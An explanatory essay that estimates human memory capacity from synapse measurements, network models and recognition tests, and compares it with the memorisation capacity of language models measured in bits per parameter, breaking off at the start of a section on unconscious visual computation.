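Performance on an exam such as Humanity's Last Exam depends partly on how much someone can remember. Neuroscientists estimate the brain's physical capacity for memory by multiplying its number of synapses, roughly 10^14 to 10^15, by the number of bits each could hold.

### Twenty-six sizes of synapse

Most excitatory synapses sit on a dendritic spine, and the volume of the spine's head is a good guide to the strength of the synapse. Volume varies continuously, so it could in principle take any number of values, but if the brain sets it imprecisely, small differences carry no information. The number of useful sizes therefore depends on how large the errors are.

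Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, found a way to estimate those errors. They reconstructed a 6 × 6 × 5 micrometre block of rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories. In a few places, one axon had formed two synapses on the same dendrite, so both synapses had received the same spikes and belonged to the same receiving neuron. If activity determines strength, they should have ended up the same size, and any difference between them is error.

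For each pair, the researchers calculated the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of the two volumes divided by their mean. The median CV was 0.083. Synapses from one axon onto dendrites of different neurons, which receive the same incoming spikes, had a CV of 0.39. Across the sample, the largest spine heads had about 60 times the volume of the smallest.

To count the sizes, Bartol and colleagues divided this range into intervals, each wide enough to include 69% of the synapses that belong to it. On a bell curve, 69% of values lie within 1.015 standard deviations of the mean, so each interval has a width of 2 × 1.015 × 0.083 = 0.1685 times its mean. Each size is then 1.1685 times the one below it:

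number of sizes = log 60 / log 1.1685 = 26.3
bits = log₂ 26.3 = 4.7

The 69% threshold is a convention from psychophysics, the study of how people detect faint signals. A stricter threshold of 76% gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits, so the choice hardly affects the result. But at 69%, 31% of synapses fall in the wrong interval, so someone reading a synapse's size couldn't be sure whether the reading was right or, if it was wrong, which neighbouring size was correct. This uncertainty amounts to about 1.2 bits, which would leave about 3.5 of the 4.7 bits.

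The CV comes from only 17 pairs, ten from the block and seven from two other rats. The researchers found 20 pairs but left out three from an unusual group of three synapses sharing one axon terminal. Random pairs would match this closely only about once in 5,000 tries, so the similarity is real, but the degree of similarity is much less certain. Data from one part of the rat hippocampus also may not apply to the rest of the brain or to people.

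A larger study of the mouse visual cortex suggests that shared history controls synapse size less finely. Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, examined 160 pairs of synapses that joined the same two neurons, often on different branches. The sizes formed two overlapping groups, small and large. Synapses in a pair tended to belong to the same group, but within a group their exact sizes were unrelated, as one would expect if history switched synapses between two states. About 23% of all synapses between these neurons were in the large group, and a two-state switch with those odds can store at most 0.78 bits.

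Both results could be right. The rat pairs were within a few micrometres of each other on one dendrite, so they may have shared local conditions as well as a history. Synapses also often change size spontaneously, even without activity, as Dvorkin and Ziv (2016) note in *Relative Contributions of Specific Activity Histories and Spontaneous Processes to Size Remodeling*. Any part of a synapse's size that comes from such changes holds no information about what the animal has learnt.

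### Revised estimates

Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the rat block with a different method. They sorted 288 spine heads by volume and put the smallest in a bin with every head whose CV with it was below the median CV of the same-history pairs. The smallest remaining head started the next bin, and so on. This gave 24 bins, with a standard error of 5.4. The distribution of heads across the bins carried 4.1 bits per synapse, compared with the log₂ 24 = 4.59 bits it would have carried if the bins had been equally full.

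The new method is less sensitive to outliers. Adding one very large spine head from an earlier study raises its count of sizes from 24 to 25, whereas the old method would then count 39. The old method counts every size that would fit between the smallest and largest heads, even where there are gaps in the data.

The median CV for the ten pairs in the new analysis's block was 0.12. Much of the increase from 0.083 may be due to a change of formula. Samavat and colleagues calculated each pair's standard deviation by dividing by N − 1, which for two values gives a result √2 times as large as dividing by N. If the original study divided by N, dividing by N − 1 instead would raise its CV to 0.083 × √2 = 0.117, and its own method would then give about 19 sizes, or 4.3 bits.

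The bin width is a choice, although Samavat and colleagues say that their method has no free parameters. Half the pairs have a CV above the median, so two synapses with the same history would often be too different to share a bin. The method would then count them as different sizes, even though under its assumptions they record the same thing.

Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, used published measurements from eight mammals, including humans. Because they had no same-history pairs for most of these species, they estimated the smallest meaningful difference in size from random variation in the number of molecules of actin, a protein that gives spines their shape. Spine volumes and surface areas carried 1.9 to 3.4 bits, enough to distinguish about 4 to 10 sizes. Spine volume in the rat hippocampus carried 2.7 to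 2.8 bits.

Changing the assumed variation by 50% can change the number of bits in their result by as much as 40%. *From generative AI to the brain* (2025) also describes the number of synaptic strengths as unsettled. It compares synapses with AI parameters stored in 4 bits, which can take 16 values. Estimates for the synapse fall both above and below 16.

### The petabyte claim

At 4.7 bits each, 10^14 synapses could hold 4.7 × 10^14 bits, or about 59 terabytes, and 10^15 could hold about 590 terabytes. The Salk Institute's press release, *Memory Capacity of the Brain is 10 Times More Than Previously Thought* (2016), gave a larger figure. In it, study co-author Terrence Sejnowski said the measurements raised conservative estimates tenfold, to "at least a petabyte".

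A petabyte is 1,000 terabytes, or 8 × 10^15 bits. At 4.7 bits per synapse, storing that much would take 1.7 × 10^15 synapses, more than the top of the usual range. The press release gives no calculation, and the scientific paper gives no total for the whole brain. Since 10^15 synapses would hold 4.7 petabits, someone may have confused bits with bytes.

The "10 times" in the headline is also misleading, because a synapse's capacity grows with the logarithm of the number of sizes it can have. The Salk Institute explained that researchers had previously classed synapses only as small, medium or large, and that there now seemed to be about ten times as many sizes. A synapse with three possible sizes can store 1.6 bits and one with 26 can store 4.7, so the capacity of each synapse would be about three times as large.

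*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), which compares the world's computing resources with brains, still puts the brain's memory at about a petabyte (10^15 bytes). It cites Bartol and colleagues for 4.7 distinguishable states per synapse, but they reported 4.7 bits. A synapse with 4.7 states would hold only 2.2 bits, and 10^15 of them would hold about 280 terabytes.

All these totals use the same number of bits for every synapse in the brain, which is unlikely to be right. Karbowski and Urban found that spines in the cerebellum are so uniform in size that they carry only 35 to 45% of the information they could.

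### Why less can be recovered than stored

To use the full physical capacity, the brain would have to read the size of each synapse separately. It has only the spikes of neurons to go by, and each neuron adds up signals from thousands of synapses. Individual synapses are also unreliable. In the hippocampus, a spike typically gets a response from the second neuron only 10 to 20% of the time. Bartol and colleagues calculated how many spikes it takes to average out this randomness:

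number of spikes = (1 − p) / (p × CV²)

Here p is the probability that a spike releases the chemical signal. If p is 0.1 and the CV is 0.083, the result is 1,306 spikes, or nearly 22 minutes at one spike per second. People recognise a face in well under a second. The brain can get a faster answer by combining many synapses, but then several synapses store what one could have held.

Memories also interfere with one another because they share synapses. The standard model of this is the network the American physicist John Hopfield described in 1982. Each neuron in it is either on (+1) or off (−1) and connects to every other neuron. To store a pattern, the network multiplies the values of each pair of neurons and adds the product to the weight between them. Suppose four neurons store the pattern +1, +1, −1, −1. The weights between the first two neurons and between the last two are +1, and the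 other weights are −1.

Now suppose the network receives a damaged version, +1, +1, −1, +1. The fourth neuron multiplies each of the other values by the weight connecting it to that neuron and adds the results:

(−1 × 1) + (−1 × 1) + (1 × −1) = −3

The total is negative, so the neuron switches to −1 and the pattern is complete again. A second pattern would add its own products to the same weights and so interfere with the first. In a large network, recall breaks down at about 0.14 patterns per neuron. A network of 1,000 neurons can therefore store about 140 patterns of 1,000 bits each, or 140,000 bits. Such a network has about a million connections, counting each direction separately, so it stores 0.14 bits per synapse.

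Interference causes this limit, not imprecise weights, since the model stores every weight exactly. Giving real synapses more sizes would not remove it.

Other networks can store more per synapse. In the model that David Willshaw and colleagues published in 1969, synapses are either on or off, and a synapse turns on the first time the neurons at both ends are active together. Only a small fraction of neurons are active in each pattern, so patterns overlap less. Under ideal conditions, this network stores 0.69 bits per synapse. In 1988 the physicist Elizabeth Gardner calculated the most that any set of weights could store, regardless of how the network learned them. A neuron with 1,000 inputs can learn the correct yes-or-no answers to about 2,000 random patterns, or 2 bits per synapse. This limit holds even if the weights have unlimited precision.

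In *Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype extraction*, Lansner, Knoblauch and colleagues (2026) simulated networks with seven learning rules and recovered 0.16 to 0.55 bits per weight. For six of the rules, they counted the two connections between a pair of neurons as one weight, because both have the same strength. A brain would need a separate synapse for each direction, which lowers the range to about 0.08 to 0.28 bits per synapse.

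*The mechanisms for pattern completion and pattern separation in the hippocampus* (Rolls, 2013) applied similar theory to CA3, a part of the hippocampus whose neurons connect heavily with one another. In the rat, each CA3 neuron receives about 12,000 synapses from other CA3 neurons. If 2% of neurons are active in each memory, the network can store about 36,000 patterns. If each neuron is either on or off, it carries 0.14 bits per pattern, which gives 36,000 × 0.14 / 12,000 = 0.42 bits per synapse. That is less than a tenth of the 4.7 bits measured in a neighbouring part of the hippocampus.

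The number of patterns a network can store is different from the amount of information it can store. *Emergence and maintenance of modularity in neural networks* extrapolates from a model to estimate that the human cortex could store 1.6 billion patterns. If each pattern recorded one bit for each of the cortex's 16 billion neurons, the total would be about 2.6 × 10^19 bits, or at least 26,000 bits for every synapse in the brain. The patterns would therefore have to contain far less than one bit per neuron. *Population sparseness determines strength of Hebbian plasticity for maximal memory lifetime* reports that the settings that maximize the number of patterns a network can store do not necessarily maximize the bits stored per synapse.

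### New memories overwrite old ones

The Hopfield and Willshaw limits assume that learning stops before the network is overloaded, but people go on learning for life. If synapses have a limited number of sizes, new memories gradually erase old ones. For example, if each new memory resets 1% of synapses at random, 37% of the synapses that recorded an old memory are still untouched after 100 more memories, and fewer than 1% after 500. Resetting only 0.1% per memory would make memories last ten times as long, but each would start with a tenth as many synapses and be harder to detect.

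Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, looked for the best compromise in a model neuron that had to tell patterns it had learnt from new ones. On-or-off synapses stored at most about 0.11 bits each, and synapses with unlimited precision did no better. On-or-off synapses stored this much only when the neuron had few of them. Beyond a certain number, quadrupling the synapses just doubled the total information stored. Giving each synapse more possible sizes then helped, but only up to a point. When the neuron had to learn associations instead, capacity was two to four times as high.

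This table shows what each figure would mean for the whole brain.

| Basis | Bits per synapse | 10^14 synapses | 10^15 synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes, Bartol and colleagues | 4.7 | 59 TB | 590 TB |
| Sizes, Samavat and colleagues (lower figure) | 4.1 | 51 TB | 510 TB |
| Sizes, Karbowski and Urban | 1.9 to 3.4 | 24 to 43 TB | 240 to 430 TB |
| Gardner's limit | 2 | 25 TB | 250 TB |
| Willshaw network | 0.69 | 8.6 TB | 86 TB |
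| Hopfield network | 0.14 | 1.8 TB | 18 TB |

Hopfield's 0.14 bits per synapse gives a total of 1.8 to 18 terabytes, about 34 times less than 4.7 bits would give. This is only a rough guide to the brain's retrievable capacity, because the brain is not a Hopfield network and its activity is much sparser. Still, none of these models supports estimating how much a person could remember by multiplying the number of synapses by 4.7 bits.

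Fan and Mysore, in *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities*, found that the synapses of a model network together carry more information about the stored patterns than the sum of what each carries alone. Examining synapses one at a time can therefore miss part of what a network has stored. The finding does not raise the physical capacity, which already allows for every combination of synapse sizes.

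### What rewiring adds

The brain can also store information by changing which neurons connect. Knoblauch, Körner and colleagues (2014), in *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia*, modelled this with "potential synapses", places where an axon passes close enough to a dendrite for a synapse to grow. In their model, synapses that a memory needs become stable, while others disappear and new ones grow elsewhere at random. Over time, more synapses end up where they are useful.

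In one small example, a fully connected network has 49 synapses, of which 21 remain switched off after learning. Removing those 21 does not change what the network recalls, but the same information now takes up only 28 synapses. The information stored per synapse rises by 75%, and the freed synapses could store something else.

If a synapse can connect to any of n neurons, its choice of partner carries at most log₂ n bits. *Invariant visual object and face learning in the ventral cortical visual pathway* estimates that a small region of cortex within 2 mm contains about 260,000 pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons. Choosing one of them takes about 18 bits, far more than any estimate of the information stored in a synapse's size. For this reason, Knoblauch and colleagues suggest that synaptic strengths may hold negligible information compared with the wiring.

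The figure of 18 bits is too high for a neuron with many synapses, because it doesn't matter which synapse goes to which partner. If a neuron connects to 10,000 of the 260,000 cells, specifying which ones takes about 6.1 bits per synapse. For 10^14 synapses, that is 76 terabytes. Adding the information stored in synapse sizes, as estimated by Bartol and colleagues, would bring the total to about 135 terabytes. Axons pass near only some of the cells around them, so the real number of choices is smaller.

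Like the figure for synapse sizes, this is a physical capacity, and much of the brain's wiring reflects genes and chance rather than experience. But Knoblauch and colleagues found that a model network can recall almost as much as the limit on wiring allows when each memory activates very few neurons. Rewiring could therefore raise the retrievable capacity well above the Hopfield figure, though each memory would have to be repeated many times.

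### Whether memories are stored in synapses

All these estimates assume that the brain stores memories in its synapses. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* describes the standard view that the engram, the physical trace of a memory, is a pattern of synaptic strengths. Learning changes synapses in the sea slug *Aplysia*. Certain patterns of activity cause long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting increase in synaptic strength, and teaching mice to fear a stimulus causes LTP in the amygdala, a region involved in fear. Researchers have also brought back memories by stimulating the neurons that were active during learning, as Cook (2026) recounts in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate*.

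Cook nevertheless doubts that synapses can preserve a memory for life. He draws on a list of objections by the cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman:

- Two neurons must fire within 40 to 60 milliseconds of each other to change a synapse, but animals can associate events that are hours apart.
- Most spines in the hippocampus are replaced within two weeks, but memories can last for decades.
- Fruit-fly larvae that learn to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, although the relevant synapses come apart during metamorphosis.
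- Mice with a mutation that reduces LTP in the hippocampus can still learn a task that depends on the hippocampus.

Defenders of the standard view can answer some of these objections, though the fruit-fly result is harder to explain. Large spines can last for months or years, even if small ones may vanish within days. Rolls suggests that the hippocampus may hold memories for only days, weeks or months while the cortex builds a longer-lasting store. If so, losing hippocampal spines would not erase old memories. Weak signals can also have a lasting effect if a stronger signal reaches a neighbouring synapse within an hour, which partly explains the gap in timing. The mutation reduced LTP but did not abolish it.

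Another reply is that memories depend on large populations of synapses, so the loss of any one hardly matters. Karbowski and Urban point out that the distribution of spine sizes in the human hippocampus barely changes from early childhood to old age. This is weak evidence, because shuffling the sizes among the spines would leave the distribution the same but destroy the memories.

The experiments that stimulate neurons show which cells take part in a memory, but they too leave open whether those cells store it in their synapses or in their nuclei. Stimulating a cell might bring the memory back in either case.

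Cook speculates that some or all long-term memories are stored in the nucleus of neurons. A skin cell remains a skin cell for decades because of which genes it uses, and he suggests that neurons could record memories in a similar way. Spikes would send calcium into the nucleus and change which genes are active. This pattern of active genes would later alter passing calcium signals, which would in turn affect the neuron's spikes. Cook acknowledges that such ideas are not widely accepted, because information would have to travel from synapse to nucleus and back in the second it takes to recall something.

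If only long-lasting spines store long-term memories, the synaptic estimate falls. In the mouse cortex, 23% of the synapses that Dorkenwald and colleagues studied were in the large group. If the same share of human synapses held lasting memories, the estimate would fall from 59 terabytes to about 14. It would fall further because large synapses cover a narrower range of sizes. Gershman proposes that synapses hold some kinds of information and molecules inside the cell hold others. If so, the synaptic total would cover only part of memory.

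If all long-term memories were stored in the nuclei of neurons, counting synapses would not help estimate how much a person could remember for life. Each of the 86 billion neurons would need to store only about 5,500 bits to match 59 terabytes. DNA has room for far more, and one proposed way of storing memories in it is methylation, the attachment of small chemical tags to DNA. Human DNA has roughly 28 million sites where cells commonly attach these tags, and one bit at each site in every neuron would total about 300 petabytes. Nobody has shown that neurons use these sites to store what a person learns, or how many of the bits they could read back.

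## How much people and language models can be shown to remember

Counting synapses, or chemical tags on DNA, gives at most a limit on what a brain could hold. To find out how much people do remember, psychologists give them something to study and test them on it later. The result is a score such as 92% correct, which researchers must convert into bits to compare it with a computer's memory.

### From a test score to bits

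Suppose a woman looks at 2,500 pictures and is then shown pairs, each with one old picture and one new one. She picks the old one 92% of the time. A guess is right half the time, so her 8% of errors suggest she guessed on about 16% of the pairs and recognised the old picture in the other 84%.

The psychologist Thomas Landauer, whose estimate of 10^9 bits Merkle preferred to the synapse counts, found a way to turn such a score into bits. Brady, Konkle and colleagues (2008), in *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details*, explain how it works. Imagine that every picture has a random code of b bits and that the woman remembers the codes of the pictures she has seen. She has to guess whenever the new picture happens to share a code with any of the old ones. With n old pictures, the chance that a new one avoids all their codes is (1 − 2^(−b))^n. This must equal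 2p − 1, the share of pairs on which she did not guess, where p is the share she got right. The length of the code is then:

b = −log₂[1 − (2p − 1)^(1/n)]

For p = 0.92 and n = 2,500, 2p − 1 is 0.84, and its 2,500th root is about 1/14,300 less than 1. So there must be about 14,300 possible codes, and telling them apart takes 13.8 bits.

Landauer got similar code lengths from quite different tests. A score of 99% on 20 pictures gave 10.0 bits, and 86% on 400 gave 10.2 bits. The formula fails for a perfect score, which would need an infinitely long code, so the test has to be hard enough for people to make mistakes. The code length doesn't measure how much of a picture someone could describe. Remembering 80% of 100 landscapes gives the same length as remembering 80% of 100 coloured letters.

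Multiplying code length by the number of pictures can overstate how much a recognition test shows someone remembers. For the woman, 13.8 bits times 2,500 pictures gives 34,500 bits. But a list of all 14,300 codes, with a tick beside each one she had seen, would earn the same score and take up only 14,300 bits.

### Two bits per second

Landauer published his main analysis in 1986. According to Merkle, he reviewed his own and others' experiments, in which volunteers read text, looked at pictures, or heard words, sentences, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. The volunteers were tested minutes to days later, often with true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, so even a vague memory would count. Some experiments also tested people who had never seen the material, and the difference in scores between the two groups showed how much the volunteers had learnt rather than guessed.

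Landauer divided the number of bits retained by the time spent studying and got close to 2 bits per second for every kind of material. Shepard's picture experiment, which Standing recounts in *Learning 10,000 Pictures* (1973), is one example. People saw 612 pictures for about six seconds each, then identified the picture they had seen in 98% of test pairs. Landauer's formula converts this result to 13.9 bits per picture, or 2.3 bits per second.

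A person who remembered 2 bits per second for 16 hours a day would accumulate 2.9 × 10^9 bits in 70 years, or about 370 megabytes. Landauer estimated a total of somewhat over 10^9 bits, and Merkle thought this was probably accurate to within a factor of ten.

The rate is better supported than the lifetime total. Nobody studies all day as hard as a volunteer in an experiment, and people will forget much of what they retain for minutes or days within a year. In the 1880s the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables and forgot about half of each list within an hour. He still knew about a fifth after two days, and the same after 20 days (Woodman and Polyn, 2026, *Visual memory*). A uniform rate of 2 bits per second may also reflect how fast people form lasting memories, which need not depend on how much they can store.

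People can handle information faster than this when they don't have to keep it. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) estimates that an advanced typist works at about 10 bits per second. Competitors in memory contests can also exceed Landauer's rate for a few minutes.

### Ten thousand pictures

Standing set out to find the limits of picture memory. In his largest test, five students looked at 10,000 photographs, 2,000 a day for five days, each for five seconds. Straight after the last session they saw 160 pairs and chose wrongly in 27.2 of them on average, a score of 83%. Woodman and Polyn's review gives more than 90% after a week, but 83% is the figure in the original paper. Corrected for guessing, it means that the students recognised about 6,600 of the 10,000 pictures:

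10,000 × (160 − 2 × 27.2) / 160 = 6,600

Standing found no sign of a limit on how many pictures people could remember. As the number of pictures grew, people remembered a slightly smaller share of them but always a larger number. He calculated that someone who saw a million striking pictures would recognise 731,400 of them, but this is a large extrapolation, since nobody in that part of the experiment had seen more than 1,000. Individuals also differed greatly. One unusual volunteer remembered only about 250 of 1,000 ordinary pictures, while the average was 770.

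Landauer's formula gives 14.6 bits per picture for Standing's result, or 146,000 bits in all. That is 2.6 bits per second, which agrees well with Landauer's rate. But a checklist with one bit for each possible code would need only about 24,000 bits, or 0.4 bits per second. Estimates from the same data can therefore differ by a factor of six, depending on what is counted.

The new pictures in Standing's pairs were usually nothing like the old ones, so a student who remembered only "a wedding" could often choose correctly. In a harder test by Brady and colleagues, fourteen adults spent 5.5 hours looking at 2,500 objects for three seconds each, then saw 300 pairs of three kinds.

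| The new picture showed | Correct |
|---|---|
| A different kind of object | 92.5% |
| Another object of the same kind | 87.6% |
| The same object in another state or pose | 87.2% |

Remembering only that she had seen a door would not help a participant choose between an open door and the same door closed. The participants also did not know which objects or details the test would cover.

To convert the extra detail into bits, Brady and colleagues supposed that people stored 2 bits to tell one object from others of its kind. A similar object would then match those bits by chance a quarter of the time. People would guess wrong in half of those cases, so they would score 87.5%, as observed. Another 2 bits for the object's state bring the total from 13.8 to 17.8 bits per object, or 16.8 if half of the extra information serves both purposes. At 17.8 bits each, 2,500 objects take up about 44,500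 bits, or 5.6 kilobytes.

Brady and colleagues also point out that 17.8 bits allow about 228,000 different codes, but this isn't the number of objects a person can remember. The formula gives longer codes when people do well with more pictures, so a larger experiment could easily have produced a larger number.

These tests suited their participants because every object was a different kind of thing and was already familiar. The Psychonomic Society's *Visual long-term memory is massive, but only if the memories are meaningful* reports work by Shoval, Gronau and Makovski on how far the huge capacity of visual memory depends on meaning. If a person remembers a picture of a teapot easily because they already know about teapots, some of the information they use to recognize it was in their memory before the experiment.

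### What adults know about their language

Researchers can also estimate memory from language, because they know roughly what a fluent adult has learnt. In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) estimated how many bits it would take to pick out the facts of English from the alternatives a child might have considered. Their best guess is 12.5 million bits, within a range of 0.8 to 41 million.

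| Kind of knowledge | Bits (best guess) |
|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 750 |
| Spoken forms of 40,000 words and idioms | 400,000 |
| Meanings of those words and idioms | 12,000,000 |
| How common each one is | 80,000 |
| Grammar | 697 |

Grammar takes up so little because Mollica and Piantadosi count only how the words of a sentence group together. The three words of "Jill's sister cried" can group in two ways, so knowing the right one takes 1 bit. An 11-word sentence has 16,796 possible groupings, so it takes 14 bits. They added up these figures for 111 textbook sentences chosen to cover the main constructions of English. Linguists who think grammar is more than grouping would want a larger number, but even one a hundred times larger would be under 1% of the total.

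Nearly all of the estimate comes from the meanings of words. Mollica and Piantadosi treat a meaning as a small region in a space of 300 dimensions, where similar words lie close together. They assume that learning a word supplies about 1 bit per dimension, so 40,000 words supply 40,000 × 300 = 12 million bits. They get the 1 bit by comparing the distance between near neighbours with the distance between remote ones. Their formula for this seems to contain a slip, because it uses the standard deviation, while their formula for speech sounds uses its square. Correcting it would double the bits per dimension and bring the total to about 24 million, still within their range. Their lower bound assumes instead that a child already has all 40,000 concepts and only has to match each one to a word, which would take about 554,000 bits.

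The best guess is that a child learns about 1,900 bits of language a day for 18 years. At Landauer's rate, a person would learn a day's worth in 16 minutes. Language would then make up only about 1% of his estimate of a person's lifetime total, leaving the rest for everything else a person knows.

### What the tests leave out

Merkle notes that Landauer did not measure skills such as riding a bicycle. A learner may get better at riding without being able to say what has changed, and a test of questions would not detect the improvement. Perceptual learning, the gradual improvement in telling similar sights or sounds apart, is hard to test for the same reason. Mollica and Piantadosi allow 750 bits for the sounds of English but leave out accents, intonation and the voices of individual speakers.

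Faces are another large omission. Woodman and Polyn describe a study by Harry Bahrick and colleagues in which people could recognise almost all of their high-school classmates from yearbook photographs 50 years later. The study showed that the faces were familiar, but not how much detail people remembered about each one or how many other faces they would have known from shops, films and old workplaces.

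Some memories don't show up when a tester asks for them directly. In *Implicit effect of visual long-term memory for nonverbal objects on recognition judgment*, volunteers saw unfamiliar objects that they later found hard to recall. About three weeks afterwards, having seen an object still made them more likely to judge that they recognised it, sometimes wrongly. A test that counted only correct answers could miss such a memory or even count its effect as an error.

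Tests like these give lower bounds because a correct answer requires information, but failing to answer doesn't show that the information is missing. A man who correctly gives the birthdays of 20 friends must remember at least 20 × log₂ 365 ≈ 170 bits. He may know more, and a birthday he can't recall may come back to him when he hears the name of the month. More questions can raise the total but never lower it. However, Brady and colleagues warn that the bits from different questions may overlap. Someone who remembers that a door was open may know from the same memory which way it faced, so counting both answers in full would overstate how much she remembers.

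Landauer's lifetime figure is a looser estimate because it extrapolates a measured rate over decades. It could be too high if most of what people learn fades, or too low if skills and faces take up far more room than facts. Hunter challenged the figure in 1988, and Landauer replied with an article, cited by Mollica and Piantadosi, whose title describes the figure as an estimate of how much people remember and "not of underlying cognitive capacities".

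### Bits per parameter

Researchers can measure a language model's memory much more thoroughly than a person's. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random sequences. These contain no patterns to learn, so a model could predict a sequence only if it had memorised it.

Each sequence had 64 tokens (the units of text a model reads), drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token therefore carried log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, and each sequence carried 704 bits. An untrained model can only give each possible token a probability of 1/2,048. If training raises the probability of the correct token to 1/2, only 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the model has memorised 10 bits of that token. Morris and colleagues added up the memorised bits across all the sequences.

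The models memorised small sets of sequences completely. As the sets grew, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at an amount roughly proportional to the number of parameters. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete sequences. The average was 3.5 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision, though it is usually quoted as 3.6. At 32-bit precision, the average rose only to 3.8.

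A parameter thus resembles a synapse in that much of its physical capacity does not help the network remember anything. The result is higher than Gardner's limit of 2 bits per connection, but her limit applies to a single layer of simple neurons. Morris and colleagues call their figure a lower bound because training may not find the best way to use the parameters. The models in this experiment had at most 20 million parameters, so applying the figure to a model with a trillion assumes that it still holds for models 50,000 times larger.

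In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) used invented facts instead of random sequences. They wrote biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. The place of work added no information because the employer determined it. The other facts and the person's pronoun contained about 48 bits per person, not counting the name. After enough training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, so one biography took up roughly 24 parameters. The models could also use what they had learnt to answer questions such as when a person was born, whereas Morris and colleagues tested only how well a model could predict the original sequence.

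"Enough training" meant about 1,000 exposures to each fact. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, models exposed to each useful fact 100 times stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Compressing trained models from 16 bits per parameter to 8 did not reduce the knowledge they stored, but at 4 bits they kept only 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. A commercial model trained on web pages may therefore store much less than 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when the facts are rarely mentioned.

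Models trained on real text also have far less capacity per word. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 500 tokens. It therefore has to rely mainly on patterns that many texts share. In their experiments, models began to learn such patterns once their capacity was full.

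If facts take up a predictable amount of space, it should be possible to estimate a model's size from how much it knows. Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried this with 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity. The questions were about facts that can't be worked out from anything else, such as the year a minor museum opened or the specialism of a little-cited computer scientist. He tested 93 models whose sizes are public, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and found that accuracy rose steadily with each tenfold increase in size. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, though models as a whole have become much better at reasoning.

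Li used this relation to estimate the sizes of models whose developers haven't disclosed them. The estimates are rough, with a 90% range from about a third of the estimate to three times the estimate, and a model that refuses to answer will look smaller than it is. This method wouldn't work on people, because it relies on dozens of models of known size to translate a score into a number of parameters, and no one knows the memory capacity of any person.

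### Why nobody can fill a person's memory

The test with random sequences works because researchers can keep adding material until the model's memory is full. People can't be tested this way because they don't live long enough to fill their memory. If the brain could hold 1.4 × 10^13 bits, which is what 10^14 synapses would store at a Hopfield network's efficiency, filling it at 2 bits per second would take more than 200,000 years, even without sleep.

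Training also takes a lot of repetition. Morris and colleagues showed each model about two billion sequences, counting repeats. At Standing's pace of five seconds each, a person would need about 320 years to look at them all, and these models were far smaller than any in commercial use. People learn faster from fewer examples, as Standing's students did when they recognised thousands of photographs after one look, but random strings lack the meaning that helps people do this.

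A model also starts with no memories, whereas every volunteer already has a lifetime of them. An adult who stopped learning new sequences might have reached her capacity, but she might instead be tired or bored, or be forgetting old sequences as fast as she learnt new ones. Researchers can read the probability a model gives to every token, while a person in a picture test answers only "left" or "right".

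### A trillion parameters and one person

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could hold 3.6 × 10^12 bits, or 450 gigabytes. Whether that is more or less than a person can hold depends on the estimate of human memory.

| Human figure | Bits | The model holds |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of English, Mollica and Piantadosi | 1.25 × 10^7 | 290,000 times as much |
| Lifetime memory, Landauer | 10^9 | 3,600 times as much |
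| Hopfield network, 10^14 synapses | 1.4 × 10^13 | about a quarter as much |
| Synapse sizes, 10^14 synapses | 4.7 × 10^14 | less than a hundredth as much |

The machine comes out ahead if human memory is measured by Landauer's figure, but behind if it is measured by the synapse figure. Only the comparison with Landauer's figure is even roughly like with like, because both numbers come from testing what a learner remembers. The language figure covers only one subject, the Hopfield figure comes from a theoretical model, and the synapse figure is a physical capacity that nobody has shown the brain can use.

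The factor of 3,600 is very uncertain. It would be 2,000 at the rate Allen-Zhu and Li found for well-learnt facts and 1,000 at their rate for rarer ones, and Landauer's figure could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. The model's figure is also the most it could hold, while Landauer's is what a person might learn in a lifetime, with no sign that human memory ever fills up. The comparison makes it likely that a very large model can hold far more facts of the kind found in books than any one person learns. It can't show that the model has a larger memory in general, because the tests behind the human figure left out skills, faces and much else.

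If the synapse figure is used for the brain, it should be compared with the model's physical capacity. A trillion parameters at 16 bits each take up 1.6 × 10^13 bits, which reduces the brain's advantage from 130 times to about 29 times. At 32 bits per parameter, the advantage would fall to about 15 times, although the measurements of Morris and colleagues suggest that the model would remember only 9% more than at 16 bits.

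## What the brain computes in perception without awareness

Memory tests measure what people can report, but the brain also does much that they cannot report. Someone who glances at a mug knows its size, its distance and which side the handle is on, but she can't say how she worked this out. Unconscious computation is processing of this kind, which shapes perception or action but which the person cannot observe or report. Test questions do not measure it directly, so comparing people and machines by test scores alone can leave out much of what a brain does.

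### Why seeing takes computation

Many different scenes can produce the same image on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. A 1.8-metre man 20 metres away and a 0.9-metre child 10 metres away cast images of the same height. Brightness is ambiguous too, because the light a surface sends to the eye is the light falling on it multiplied by the share it reflects. White paper that reflects 80% of 100 units of light and dark grey paper that reflects 20% of 400 units both send back 80 units.

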